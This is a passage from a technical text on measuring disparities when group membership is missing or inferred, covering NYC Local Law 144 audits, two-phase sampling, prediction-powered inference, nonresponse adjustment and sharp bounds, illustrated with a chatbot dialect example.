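| Hispanic | 22 | 36 | 14 | 23 |

The Black-White gap grew 1.3-fold and the Hispanic-White gap 1.6-fold. Labgold and colleagues conclude that figures excluding cases of unknown race may understate absolute disparities.

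Much of this growth, however, comes from how the rates are calculated. Each rate divides a group's cases by its whole population. Dropping an unknown case removes it from the numerator but leaves the person in the denominator, so every rate is too low. If the unknown cases had the same racial mix as the others, including them would raise every rate and every gap about 1.6-fold. The Hispanic-White gap grew by about that much and the Black-White gap by less. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate fell from about 2.0 to 1.8. An audit that drops unknown users from both the numerator and the denominator would not show this kind of increase.

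Whether a patient's race was missing also depended on the outcome in this study. Only 3.5% of hospitalized patients had no race recorded, and all 456 patients who died had it on record, presumably because hospitals had more opportunity to ask. Dropping the unknown cases therefore removed mostly mild ones and made the disease look deadlier. Among Black patients, the share who died was 4.6% without the unknown cases and 3.1% with them. The study's counts imply that the gap between the shares of Black and White patients who were hospitalized falls from about 7 percentage points to between 5 and 6 when the unknown cases are included. Leaving out these records therefore overstated the hospitalization gap, even though it understated another disparity.

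The correction assumes that the percentages measured on patients with recorded race also hold for patients whose race wasn't recorded. This is uncertain, because the patients with recorded race include nearly all the severe cases. The percentages also changed over the months, probably because the epidemic reached different groups at different times.

*Multiple Imputation of Missing Race and Ethnicity* (Zhang, Rose and colleagues, 2022) used multiple imputation on national case records held by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where 35.8% of cases lacked race and 47.2% lacked ethnicity.

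### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection sets out what the audit must contain. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share selected in each category of sex, race and ethnicity, and in each combination of them. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest one to get an "impact ratio". The city sets no minimum ratio, but under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

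The auditor may not infer anyone's group. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the department's guidance on the law, states that employers cannot impute demographic information or use software to infer it. The rule's data requirements do not mention inference. The guidance bases this ban on the requirement to use historical data, meaning data collected while employers used the tool. In August 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still directed employers to the 2021 law, the 2023 rule and this guidance.

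The ban protects the audit from errors in inferred labels, but it excludes applicants with no recorded race or sex from the comparison. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that this happens even if the hiring tool itself infers their race or sex. Employers without enough historical data may use other employers' data or "test data", for which the city sets no standards. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found test data in which a random number generator had produced the applicants' scores.

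After public comments on a draft, the department added a requirement to publish the number of people in an unknown category, but not their selection rate. The rule requires more for categories with less than 2% of the data. An auditor may leave such a category out of the impact ratios, but must justify the exclusion and publish the category's size and selection rate. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) objects that this lets auditors leave out the groups that are often most vulnerable, such as Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. Even so, readers can calculate the missing ratio for a small group, but not for the unknown group.

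The rule's worked example shows how much this can matter. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 White applicants (52%), for an impact ratio of 0.84. The calculations leave out 250 people of unknown sex or race, according to a note. If 22 of them were rejected Black applicants whose race was not recorded, and the White selection rate stayed the same, the ratio would fall below 0.8.

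Gerchick and colleagues made a similar calculation for real audits. They collected all 116 that they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and 83% had some applicants of unknown race or sex. In several, the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. For a group with n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x unknown applicants, they bounded the selection rate by

s / (n + x) ≤ rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x).

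The lower limit on a group's selection rate assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and were rejected. The upper limit assumes that they all belong to it and were selected. Dividing these limits by the published rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio. Most published ratios were above 0.8, but 70% of them could have been below it. When Gerchick and colleagues instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

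They acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, so the 70% is a measure of how little can be ruled out from the published audits, not an estimate of how many tools break the four-fifths guideline. The ranges are too narrow in one respect, because they keep the comparison group's rate fixed even though unknown applicants could belong to that group too.

A state audit in December 2025 called enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Enforcement may be improving. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more staff and a new data analysis division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but the rule would still not require them to report the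 selection rate of unknown applicants.

### Why the unknown group's failure rate should be published

An operator knows how its system treated every user, including those whose group it doesn't know. It can therefore publish the unknown group's failure rate without collecting new data, and doing so rules out many possible gaps between groups. The table shows what an outside reader of the chatbot audit could conclude with and without that rate.

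| What the reader knows, besides the known users' results | Possible gap |
|---|---|
| 2,000 users are unknown | −12.6 to 50.0 points |
| The same, and A has 3,000 members | −9.5 to 38.1 points |
| 2,000 users are unknown, and 300 of them received failed answers | −3.5 to 22.6 points |
| The same, and A has 3,000 members | 0.5 to 14.8 points |

With only the count, as in New York, anywhere from none to all of the 2,000 unknown users could have received failed answers. Knowing the failure rate as well narrows the range by more than half.

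The unknown group's failure rate also allows a partial check on the decision to drop these users. If unknown users fail as often as known users of the same group, their overall rate should lie between 10% and 20%, apart from chance variation. The observed rate of 15% is within that range and, under the same assumption, implies that half of them belong to A, which agrees with the outside total of 3,000. A rate of 30% would have shown that the assumption was false. The 15% rate is weaker evidence that the assumption is true, because unknown users in both groups could be failing at 15%.

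A rate of 30% among the unknown users would also matter because an audit that dropped them would leave out the people the chatbot served worst. It would still report 20% for A, 10% for B and a gap of 10 points. If these users were unknown because their surnames are rare, many of them might be recent immigrants, a group that a disparity audit should cover.

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, proposes that audits state how many records lack a group and whether some groups lose more records than others. Audits should also report outcomes separately for each reason a user is unknown. Suppose 500 of the chatbot's 2,000 unknown users had refused to state their group, and 120 of them (24%) had received failed answers. The other 1,500 would have a failure rate of 12%, and the overall rate of 15% would look unremarkable. But no mix of A and B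 at their known rates could produce 24%, so this would be evidence that people who refuse to state their group differ from those who state it.

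## Asking a sample of users for their group

An auditor who can contact users can ask some of them for their group, and then doesn't have to assume anything about how inference errors relate to outcomes. The inferred labels still help the auditor decide whom to ask and make the estimate more precise. This is the double sampling mentioned earlier, which survey statisticians also call two-phase sampling.

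### Sampling within labels

The procedure has four steps:

1. Infer a label for every user.
2. Draw a random sample of a chosen size from the users with each label.
3. Ask the sampled users for their group.
4. Give each of them a weight equal to one divided by their chance of selection, and use these weights to average outcomes by reported group.

Step 4 uses the survey formula for a domain mean, with the reported group as the indicator.

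In the dialect example, the classifier recognized 95% of group A's members who received failed answers and 76% of its other members. The matrix correction gave a gap of 16.1 points instead of 10. Suppose the auditor samples 400 of the 3,100 users labeled A and 400 of the 6,900 labeled B, and everyone answers. Each sampled user labeled A gets a weight of 3,100 / 400 = 7.75, and each labeled B gets 6,900 / 400 = 17.25. The table shows what the sample contains on average.

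| Label | Reported group | Sampled users | With failed answers | Weight | Users represented | Failures represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 310 | 73.5 | 7.75 | 2,400 | 570 |
| A | B | 90 | 9.0 | 7.75 | 700 | 70 |
| B | A | 35 | 1.7 | 17.25 | 600 | 30 |
| B | B | 365 | 36.5 | 17.25 | 6,300 | 630 |

The failure rates are 600 / 3,000 = 20% for A and 700 / 7,000 = 10% for B, so the estimate centers on the true gap of 10 percentage points.

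The classifier's errors depend on the outcome here, but they don't bias the estimate because its calculation doesn't use error rates. The weights depend only on each user's chance of selection, which the auditor set and knows exactly. A user with a 1 in 17.25 chance of selection counts 17.25 times if selected, which averages out to once. Even with a useless classifier, the estimate would be centered on 10 points, though it would be less precise.

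### What a few heavily weighted users do to the estimate

The variance of the estimated gap is approximately

Σₕ Nₕ² (1 − nₕ / Nₕ) Sₕ² / nₕ,

where Nₕ is the number of users with label h, nₕ is the number sampled, and Sₕ² is the variance, among users with that label, of each user's contribution to the gap. The contribution is (Y − μ(A)) / N(A) for a member of A and −(Y − μ(B)) / N(B) for a member of B. In the example, the standard error is 2.4 points, so a typical 95% interval runs from 5.2 to 14.8. Asking 800 users at random, without regard to their labels, would give a standard error of 2.8 points.

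Only about 35 of the 400 users sampled from label B belong to A. They make up 10% of the sampled members of A but represent 20% of the group. Changing one of their answers from good to failed would raise A's estimated failure rate by 0.58 percentage points, compared with 0.26 points for a member labeled A. On average, fewer than two of the 35 received failed answers, and about one sample in six includes no one in A who was labeled B and received a failed answer. Because of the unequal weights, the 345 sampled members of A give an estimate about as precise as 311 equally weighted members would.

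Most of group A's members are labeled A, so sampling 700 users labeled A and 100 labeled B would find about 551 members of A instead of 345. But the standard error of the gap would rise to 3.6 points. Group B's rate would be much less precise, and even A's would be slightly less precise, because the sample would include about nine members of A labeled B, each with a weight of 69.

### Allocating the sample

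The usual rule for dividing a sample between strata is Neyman allocation, which makes each stratum's sample size proportional to the stratum's population size times its standard deviation. Here it gives 432 users labeled A and 368 labeled B. The standard error is still 2.4 points, so equal samples were already close to the best choice.

The auditor can do much better by sampling on the outcome as well as the label. The operator already knows whose answers failed but not which group those users belong to, and a mistake about the group of a user with a failed answer changes the estimated gap nearly five times as much as a mistake about another user's group. The table shows the best allocation of 800 users among the four combinations of label and outcome.

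| Label | Answer | Users | Share belonging to A | Sampled | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Failed | 640 | 89% | 173 | 3.7 |
| A | Did not fail | 2,460 | 74% | 190 | 12.9 |
| B | Failed | 660 | 5% | 119 | 5.5 |
| B | Did not fail | 6,240 | 9% | 318 | 19.6 |

The standard error falls by half, to 1.2 points. Sampling 200 users from each combination would be simpler and give a standard error of 1.3 points. The weights are essential in either case, because both samples deliberately overrepresent failed answers.

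The best allocation depends on the shares of users belonging to A, which the auditor doesn't know at the start, so one solution is to sample in waves. Kluger and Bates (2026), in *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference*, begin with a uniform random sample and use it to estimate which measurements would reduce the variance most. Later waves favor people whose predictions, if wrong, are likely to have a large effect on the estimate.

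The weights then have to account for the waves. Let π₁ and π₂ be a user's chances of selection in two waves, and let I₁ and I₂ equal 1 if each wave selects the user. The weight is

w = c × I₁ / π₁ + (1 − c) × (1 − I₁) × I₂ / [(1 − π₁) × π₂],

where c is fixed in advance, for instance as the first wave's planned share of the sample. The second term includes 1 − π₁ because it counts only users whom the first wave missed. Every user must have some chance of selection in each wave, however uninformative they seem.

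Kluger and Bates tested the method in five experiments, one of which used a binary variable whose prediction errors depended on the outcome. Adaptive sampling matched the precision of a uniform sample up to about 1.8 times as large. Using six waves instead of two helped modestly in some experiments, and using 26 brought no clear further benefit. An auditor could therefore spend a quarter of the budget on a first wave, as most of these experiments did, and the rest on one or two more waves.

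Auditors comparing many groups also have to decide how precise each group's estimate should be. A sample that is best for estimating the overall average may include almost nobody from small groups. Hidiroglou (2025), in *Sampling for business surveys at Statistics Canada*, applies a compromise called power allocation to industries and provinces. This method divides the sample in proportion to each group's size raised to a power between 0 and 1, and a lower power gives small groups a larger share.

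### Members found in the wrong stratum

Survey statisticians call the 35 members of A found under label B stratum jumpers. Favre Martinoz, Haziza and Beaumont define these as units that would have been in a different stratum if the information used for sampling had been accurate. In business surveys, often 5% to 10% of units are jumpers. A large company that the register lists as small can have a high revenue and a high weight, so it may dominate the estimate. The usual estimators have virtually no bias in this situation but can be very unstable.

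A single respondent can distort the estimate less when outcomes are yes-or-no, because a failed answer counts as 1 whoever receives it. An audit of loan amounts would be more like a business survey, where a few large values can dominate the estimate. One remedy is winsorization, which reduces the largest values or weights. This makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias.

A user labeled B who reports belonging to A counts as a member of A but keeps the original selection weight of 17.25. The user was drawn from label B with a chance of 1 in 17.25 and represents other users labeled B, so it would be a mistake to move the user into stratum A and change the weight to 7.75.

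In the dialect example, giving all sampled members of A the same weight would produce a failure rate of 75.3 / 344.5 = 21.9%. The rate for B would stay at 10%, so the estimated gap would be 11.9 points. The rate for A is too high because members of A who were labeled A failed more often than those labeled B, and equal weights give those labeled A too much influence. Estimating the size of group A correctly would not help, since any common weight gives the same 21.9%.

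Mulrow and Woodburn's *An Investigation of Stratification Errors* compares ways of handling this problem at the US Internal Revenue Service. The agency stratified its annual sample of about 85,000 corporate tax returns mainly by company size, and about 3.5% of the sampled returns were in the wrong stratum. Over three quarters of these errors came from confusing dollars with dollars and cents, which made a company look 100 times too large or too small.

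A simulation used a population of about 25,000 records, built to resemble the real one and divided into 11 strata. Adding two zeros to a company's assets, or removing two digits, put 1%, 3% or 5% of the records in the wrong stratum. The simulation then drew 100 samples. The "basic" method corrected the values but kept the original strata and weights. A second method moved each misplaced return to its correct stratum and changed the stratum's population count by one. The third assumed that the same proportion of unsampled companies needed to move, and adjusted the population counts accordingly.

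With 3% of records misplaced, the basic method's average estimate of total assets was within 0.03% of the truth. The second method's estimate was 3.9% too high overall, and almost 80% too high in some of the top strata. The third method's was 0.7% too high. These preliminary results covered only bias, so they do not show which method had the smallest total error.

Burgard and colleagues, whose work Krapavickaitė (2022) describes in *Impact of Stratum Composition Changes on the Accuracy of the Estimates*, hold that the original weights no longer apply once a business has changed stratum. They recommend calculating new ones from the estimated size of each corrected stratum, which did better in their simulation than smoothing the weights with a model. In Krapavickaitė's own simulation, even a low probability of changing stratum can greatly affect the variance, which explains the appeal of more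 even weights.

In the business-survey simulations in *Estimation of Domain Means from Business Surveys* (Xu, Landsman and Graubard, 2021), smoothed weights worked well when the weights were unrelated to the outcome, but could produce marked bias when they were related. They are related in the dialect example, where 24% of A's members with the low weight received failed answers, compared with 5% of those with the high weight. Before smoothing the weights, an auditor should therefore compare outcomes between members of the same group who had different labels. The comparison will be rough here because one of these sets has only 35 users.

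The rule also applies when labels change over time. *Comparison of the conditional bias and Kokic and Bell methods* describes surveys in which businesses respond two years in a row and keep their initial weights, even if they have changed since. If a chatbot's operator retrains its classifier after drawing the sample, the old labels still determine the weights.

A related mistake is to raise the weights of the remaining accounts after removing those that do not belong in the audit. Suppose 20 of the 400 accounts sampled from label B turn out to be automated. They represent 345 accounts, so the auditor should leave them out of both groups and keep the weight of 17.25 for the other 380. Raising it to 6,900 / 380 = 18.2 would count those 345 accounts as people. Hidiroglou describes the same problem with closed businesses, which statistical agencies discover mostly among the businesses they sample.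 Keeping these businesses in the sample as zeros does not bias an estimated total but does increase its variance.

### Sampling by recorded race

Mitani and colleagues studied the problem in the hospital survey described earlier, which used recorded race to oversample minority patients. The outcome was whether patients trusted their healthcare system.

For a simulation, they generated populations of 100,000 patients, of whom 82% were White, 10% Black, 5% "other", 2% Hispanic and 1% Asian. They added recording errors based on those in the survey, then drew 2,500 patients either at random or by taking 500 from each recorded category. They repeated this 10,000 times and compared three analyses, all using self-reported race. One weighted patients by their original chance of selection. The other two used no weights, and one of these controlled for recorded race.

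The table gives the average estimated differences from White patients when recording errors depended on trust. The differences are in log-odds, the scale that logistic regression uses, where zero means no difference.

| Analysis | Asian | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | −0.50 | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| Original selection weights | −0.52 | −0.26 | 1.25 |
| No weights | −0.81 | −0.42 | 0.96 |
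| No weights, controlling for recorded race | −2.16 | −0.42 | 0.02 |

The 95% interval for Asian patients contained the true value 92% of the time with the original weights, 68% of the time without weights, and never when recorded race was added as a control. Controlling for recorded race biases the estimate because recorded race depends on both true race and the outcome, so patients of different true races who share a recorded race are not comparable. The same problem occurs in the dialect example, where comparing A with B among users with the same label would give a gap of about 7.9 points.

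Oversampling still helped despite the errors. With the original weights, the standard error for Asian patients was 0.28, compared with 0.79 in a random sample of the same size. The estimate for White patients was slightly less precise. Recording errors do reduce the benefit, and a planner should allow for them. *Effects of Misclassification of Race/Ethnicity Categories in Sampling Stratification Affects Survey Estimates* warns that a sample designed around administrative race data can have a smaller effective size than intended in the groups that matter most.

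When recording errors were nondifferential, all three analyses had little bias, and the one without weights was the most precise. Mitani and colleagues therefore recommend checking which kind of error is present and using the weights if it is unclear. Their check takes the patients recorded in a group and compares the share who report belonging to it between outcomes. These shares can differ even when the errors are nondifferential, so the check can be misleading. In the original chatbot example, 87% of the users labeled A who got failed answers belonged to A, compared with 75% of the other users labeled A, because group A gets failed answers more often. The earlier check of error rates within each true group avoids this problem if it uses the selection weights. But it needs a large sample to be convincing, so keeping the weights is the safer default.

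Weighting made a large difference in the real survey. Without weights, the odds that Hispanic patients trusted the healthcare system were 0.67 times those of White patients (95% interval 0.41 to 1.09). With weights, the ratio was 0.24 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.76).

### Combining the sample with everyone's labels

The weighted sample makes no use of the labels and outcomes of the 9,200 users whom the auditor did not ask. An estimator that does use them is

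estimate = label gap among all users + (true gap in sample − label gap in sample),

where the weights apply to both gaps in the sample. Suppose the sample shows a gap of 12.0 points by reported group and 13.5 by label. The label gap among all 10,000 users is 11.1 points, so this sample happens to exaggerate it by 2.4, and it probably exaggerates the true gap too. The combined estimate is 11.1 + (12.0 − 13.5) = 9.6 points.

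With 400 sampled users per label, this reduces the standard error from 2.4 points to 1.5. It works whatever pattern of errors the labels contain, because the sample measures their effect on the gap directly. An auditor who instead used the same sample to estimate a single misclassification matrix would again get the biased estimate of 16.1 points.

This approach belongs to a family of methods called prediction-powered inference, which combine many machine-learning predictions with a few accurate measurements. Much of the recent work assumes that the outcome is predicted, but a disparity audit predicts the group, which is a covariate (an explanatory variable). Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025) cover this case in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*. They call the estimator Predict-Then-Debias and trace it to a 2000 paper by Chen and Chen. Some other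 methods correct the function that a regression minimizes, which can fail when covariates are predicted. Predict-Then-Debias corrects the final estimate instead, so it works with any statistic that ordinary software can calculate with weights.

Poor labels could make the simple version noisier than the sample alone. Kluger and colleagues therefore multiply both label gaps by a factor estimated from the data, which approaches zero if the labels are uninformative. In large samples, the result is at least as precise as ignoring the labels. For a uniform random sample, the variance relative to that of the sample alone is

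1 − (1 − π) × r²,

where π is the share of users sampled and r is the correlation between a user's contribution to the true gap and their contribution to the label gap. With 8% of users sampled and the correlation of 0.83 in the dialect example, the variance falls by 63%. This calculation treats the 10,000 users as a sample from a larger service.

Kluger and colleagues tested the estimator on census survey data from California. They regressed income on age and disability, with disability recorded for about 1,000 of 6,000 people and predicted for the rest by a model trained on the previous year's data. The sampling was stratified by age. The confidence intervals were narrower than those from the 1,000 people alone and contained the true value about as often as they should. In some other experiments, estimates from predictions alone were wrong by a third or more. To compute confidence intervals,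 they recommend a bootstrap that repeats the original sampling design, resampling within each stratum if the sample was stratified.

A simpler method does nearly as well in the chatbot example, also giving a standard error of about 1.5 points. The auditor adjusts the weights so that the sample matches the known number of users with each label and outcome. If 80 of the 400 sampled users labeled A received failed answers, each of them gets a weight of 640 / 80 = 8, and the other 320 each get 2,460 / 320 = 7.7.

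All these gains depend on knowing every user's outcome. Sometimes the operator knows users' groups but not their outcomes, because people have to grade the answers by hand. For this case, Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, use a small graded set to learn how to fill in the missing outcomes within each group. In two medical audits, this cut the variance by about half compared with using the graded cases alone. If both the groups and the grades are missing, Predict-Then-Debias can handle predictions of both, provided the sample records the true group and grade.

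### When users do not answer

The calculations so far assume that every sampled user answers. In the hospital survey, researchers contacted 4,500 patients at one medical center and received 604 complete replies, or 13%. Mitani and colleagues acknowledge that trust in the healthcare system may have affected who replied, but did not investigate any resulting bias.

An auditor can't control which users answer, so the selection weights alone don't guarantee an unbiased estimate. The standard correction is to estimate response rates for different kinds of users and divide each respondent's weight by the rate for users like them. A chatbot's operator is well placed to do this because it knows the label and outcome of everyone it asked. The table shows the average estimated gap in the dialect example under different response patterns.

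| Who answers | Selection weights only | Also adjusted for response by label and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all users | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |
| Half of users without failed answers, a quarter of those with them | 5.8 points | 10.0 points |
| A quarter of A's members with failed answers, half of everyone else | 1.1 points | 7.2 points |

If half of all users report their group, and whether they do so doesn't depend on their group or outcome, the estimate is less precise but not biased. In the second row, users who received failed answers are less willing to report their group, which shrinks the measured gap to 5.8 points. The adjustment removes this bias completely, as imputing from the outcome did for unknown users.

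In the last row, failed answers discourage only members of A from responding. The adjustment restores the right number of failed answers overall but assigns too many of them to B, because members of A are underrepresented among the respondents with failed answers. No weighting by label and outcome can fix this, because the true group of the people who refused is unknown. An outside count of group A would hardly help to detect the problem, because the adjusted sample would imply 2,929 members instead of 3,000, and chance alone would often produce a larger difference.

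Adjustment works better if the auditor has other information that predicts both a user's group and their willingness to answer, such as the language of their messages. But each added variable divides the respondents into smaller categories, and if only 5% of the users in a category respond, the auditor has to multiply those respondents' weights by 20.

Following up with a random subset of the people who did not answer is more reliable than modeling their refusal. Suppose 400 of the 800 sampled users do not reply. The auditor could pick 80 of those 400 at random and try much harder to reach them, for example by offering payment. If all 80 answered, each would count for five nonrespondents, and the estimate would center on the true gap regardless of why people did not reply at first. In practice some of the 80 will still refuse, so the follow-up reduces the bias without eliminating it.

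If the chatbot asks users for their group before a conversation starts, its failures in that conversation cannot affect whether they reply, although earlier failures can. Privacy-protecting collection may also help if users refuse because they don't want the operator to have the information.

An open invitation, such as a banner asking all users to state their group, is a much weaker design than a random sample. If 2% of users respond, the operator can weight them to match all users on label and outcome, but the estimate still depends on assuming that they resemble the other 98% with the same label and outcome. A larger number of volunteers narrows the confidence interval without making that assumption more credible. With a random sample of 800 users, the auditor can concentrate time and money on getting answers from those selected, so fewer answers are missing and the estimate depends less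 on that assumption.

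## Bounding the disparity under weaker assumptions

Some auditors cannot contact users, or get too few answers to rely on. If they also doubt that inference errors are independent of outcomes, they can still calculate the range of disparities consistent with the data. Xin and colleagues name this approach, partial identification, as one alternative to treating inferred race as real. The range is usually wide if the auditor assumes nothing about how group and outcome are related. An auditor can narrow it by adding assumptions weaker than those needed for a single estimate.

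### One proxy cell

An auditor typically has one dataset with proxies and outcomes and another, such as the census, with proxies and groups, but none with both groups and outcomes. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) prove in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that more than one value of the disparity will then fit the data, however large the datasets are, unless the proxies perfectly predict either the group or the outcome.

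The reason is easiest to see among users with identical proxies, who make up one cell. In the dialect example, 3,100 users are labeled A. The auditor knows that 2,400 of them belong to A and that 640 received failed answers, but not how many members of A received failed answers. If that number is x, the rest of the table follows:

| True group | Failed | Did not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | 2,400 − x | 2,400 |
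| B | 640 − x | 60 + x | 700 |
| Total | 640 | 2,460 | 3,100 |

No entry can be negative, so x can be anything from 0 to 640. Its true value is 570. The weighted estimator in effect sets x to 77.4% of 640, or about 495, which is only one of the possible values.

For a cell with N users, of whom N(A) belong to A and F received failed answers, the limits are

max(0, F + N(A) − N) ≤ x ≤ min(F, N(A)).

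These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding inequalities. The lower limit exceeds zero only if there are more failures than members of B, because some failures must then belong to A.

### Combining the cells

The other cell contains the 6,900 users labeled B, of whom 600 belong to A and 660 received failed answers, so x can be anything from 0 to 600. Nothing in the data links the two cells, so the auditor adds the lower limits and the upper limits separately. Group A therefore has between 0 and 1,240 failures, and B has the rest of the 1,300. The failure rates range from 0% for A and 18.6% for B to 41.3% for A and 0.9% for B, which puts the gap between −18.6 and 40.5 points.

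Kallus and colleagues call these bounds sharp because every gap between them is consistent with the data, so only more information or a further assumption can narrow the range. The labels narrow it very little here. An auditor who knew only that A has 3,000 members and that 1,300 answers failed would get a range of −18.6 to 43.3 points.

The range for x in each cell is as wide as the smallest of the cell's four totals: members of A, members of B, failures and non-failures. To get the width of the range for the gap, add these smallest totals across cells and multiply by 1/N(A) + 1/N(B), where N(A) and N(B) are now the sizes of the whole groups. In the dialect example, the width is (640 + 600) × (1/3,000 + 1/7,000), or 59 points.

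The bounds are therefore narrow if almost everyone in each cell belongs to the same group or has the same outcome. Suppose a much better classifier recognized 98% of A and mislabeled 1% of B, with errors unrelated to the outcome. The smallest totals would be 70 and 60, and the gap would lie between 6.4 and 12.6 points. Rare outcomes also narrow the range in percentage points, but the true gap will then probably be small too.

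These bounds require no assumption about how group and outcome are related, but they require correct group probabilities. Kallus and colleagues assume that people with the same proxies have the same mix of groups in both datasets. If a larger share of people named Lee are Asian on the service than in the census, the bounds can be wrong. Sampling error also adds a margin at each end. Collecting more data shrinks these margins but not the range between the bounds.

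### Mortgages and warfarin

Kallus and colleagues tested the bounds on the public mortgage data for 2011 and 2012 that Chen and colleagues had used. They took 14,903 applications from White, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with incomes up to $100,000 and set aside the recorded race. They estimated race probabilities from the full set of such applications, using county, income, or both as proxies, then bounded the difference in approval rates between each group and the rest.

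Every range contained the true disparity, but all were fairly wide, and none excluded zero at the 5% significance level. None of the proxies predicted approval well. County predicted race better than income did, and using both was hardly better than using county alone. Like the earlier experiment, this one did not test BISG.

The researchers also tried a smoothness assumption, which limits how much the racial mix of applicants who received the same decision can change between similar incomes. With income as the proxy, this narrowed the range enough to suggest that White applicants were approved more often than Black applicants or about equally often, but the gap could still be large. An auditor can't fully test this assumption with separate datasets, although the data can show that a proposed limit is too strict.

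Their second study had much better proxies. It used data from 4,891 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies greatly between people. An algorithm recommended either a high or a low dose, divided at 35 mg a week. The researchers compared how often it recommended a high dose to patients who needed one across racial groups. As proxies for race, they used other medications and variants of two genes that are related to both race and the correct dose.

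With the genetic proxies, the bounds showed that Asian patients who needed a high dose were less likely than others to be recommended one. Adding medications to the proxies also showed that Black patients were more likely than the rest to get the correct recommendation. The comparison between White and Black patients remained unclear. Few auditors will have proxies this informative, but the study shows that the bounds can sometimes establish the direction of a disparity without an independence assumption.

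### When error rates are uncertain

An auditor may know something about the classifier's accuracy without knowing the exact misclassification matrix. The auditor can then consider every matrix in a plausible set, discard those that imply impossible counts, and use each remaining matrix to solve for the true counts. The results form a range.

Molinari (2003) studied bounds of this kind. *Skip sequencing* (2008) relates them to earlier bounds by Horowitz and Manski (1995), who assumed only an upper limit on how many records contain errors. Molinari showed that one version of the earlier bounds is equivalent to assuming that each true category has some minimum chance of being recorded correctly.

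Suppose the chatbot's auditor knows only that the classifier labels at least 75% of each group correctly. With 3,100 of 10,000 users labeled A, group A has at most 3,100 / 0.75 = 4,133 members, if the classifier mislabels a quarter of A and nobody in B. It has at least (3,100 − 2,500) / 0.75 = 800 members, if the classifier labels all of A correctly and mislabels a quarter of B. If the auditor knows only that 75% of all labels are correct, group A could have anywhere from 600 to 5,600 members, because the 2,500 wrong labels could all be in one group.

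The same approach gives a range for the disparity if inference errors are nondifferential. In the original chatbot example, 550 of the users labeled A and 750 of those labeled B received failed answers. The table shows how the range depends on what the auditor knows.

| What the auditor knows | Possible gap |
|---|---|
| At least 75% of each group is labeled correctly | 6.9 to 27.8 points |
| 75–85% of A and 5–15% of B are labeled A | 8.4 to 12.5 points |
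| The same, and A has 3,000 members | 9.1 to 11.1 points |

The smallest value in the first row, 6.9 points, is the gap computed directly from the labels, which would be correct if the classifier made no errors.

All three ranges would be unreliable in the dialect example, where errors depend on the outcome. There, the earlier table of error rates for users with failed answers gave a range of 7.9 to 23.6 points. That range contains the true disparity of 10 points only because the table includes the true rates of 95% and 10%.

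### Bracketing the gap between two estimates

Another approach uses the signs of the two covariances in the error formulas for the weighted and linear estimators. The weighted estimator's covariance is positive if members of A fail more often than members of B who have the same group probability, and the weighted gap is then too small. The linear estimator's covariance is positive if, within each true group, users with a higher probability of belonging to A fail more often, and the linear gap is then too large.

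Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, use this to bound a racial disparity. If both covariances are positive and the probabilities are calibrated, then

weighted gap ≤ δ ≤ linear gap.

If both covariances are negative, the inequalities are reversed. To bound the disparity, the auditor needs to know only the signs of the covariances, whereas a single estimate requires one of them to be zero.

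The weighted and linear gaps always have the same sign, and the linear gap is larger in magnitude. The table shows what follows when both estimates are positive.

| Members of A compared with members of B who have the same probability | Within a true group, users with a higher probability of belonging to A | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fail more often | Fail more often | Between the estimates |
| Fail more often | Fail less often | Above both estimates |
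| Fail less often | Fail more often | Below both estimates, possibly negative |

The remaining combination, with both covariances negative, is impossible here because the true gap would have to be both below the smaller estimate and above the larger one.

Apart from sampling error, the range between the two estimates therefore never includes zero. In their 2023 paper on fairness metrics, Elzayn and colleagues note that the disparity must be positive if both covariances are. So an auditor who assumes the covariances share a sign is also assuming that the estimates have the right sign.

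### The bracket in the chatbot example

In the dialect example, the weighted estimate is 7.8 points and the linear estimate is 16.1, so they bracket the true gap of 10. Both covariances are positive because members of A have a higher failure rate on average than members of B with the same label, and within group A, users labeled A have a higher failure rate than those labeled B.

The two estimates no longer bracket the true gap in the variant where users switch to standard English after a refusal. In this variant, the classifier recognizes 65% of A's members with failed answers and 83.75% of the rest. The true gap is still 10 points, but the weighted estimate is 1.9 and the linear estimate is 3.9. Both are too low because the second covariance is now negative, meaning that within group A, users labeled A get failed answers less often than those labeled B. The bounds of Kallus and colleagues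 still contain the true gap, running from −18.6 to 31.9 points.

The auditor can't distinguish these two situations from the outcomes and labels alone. Checking the signs requires some users whose group is on record. With 200 recorded members of each group, the estimated second covariance in the failing case would be negative about 93% of the time, but statistically significant only about a third of the time. A sample that small can therefore give the auditor false confidence in the bracket.

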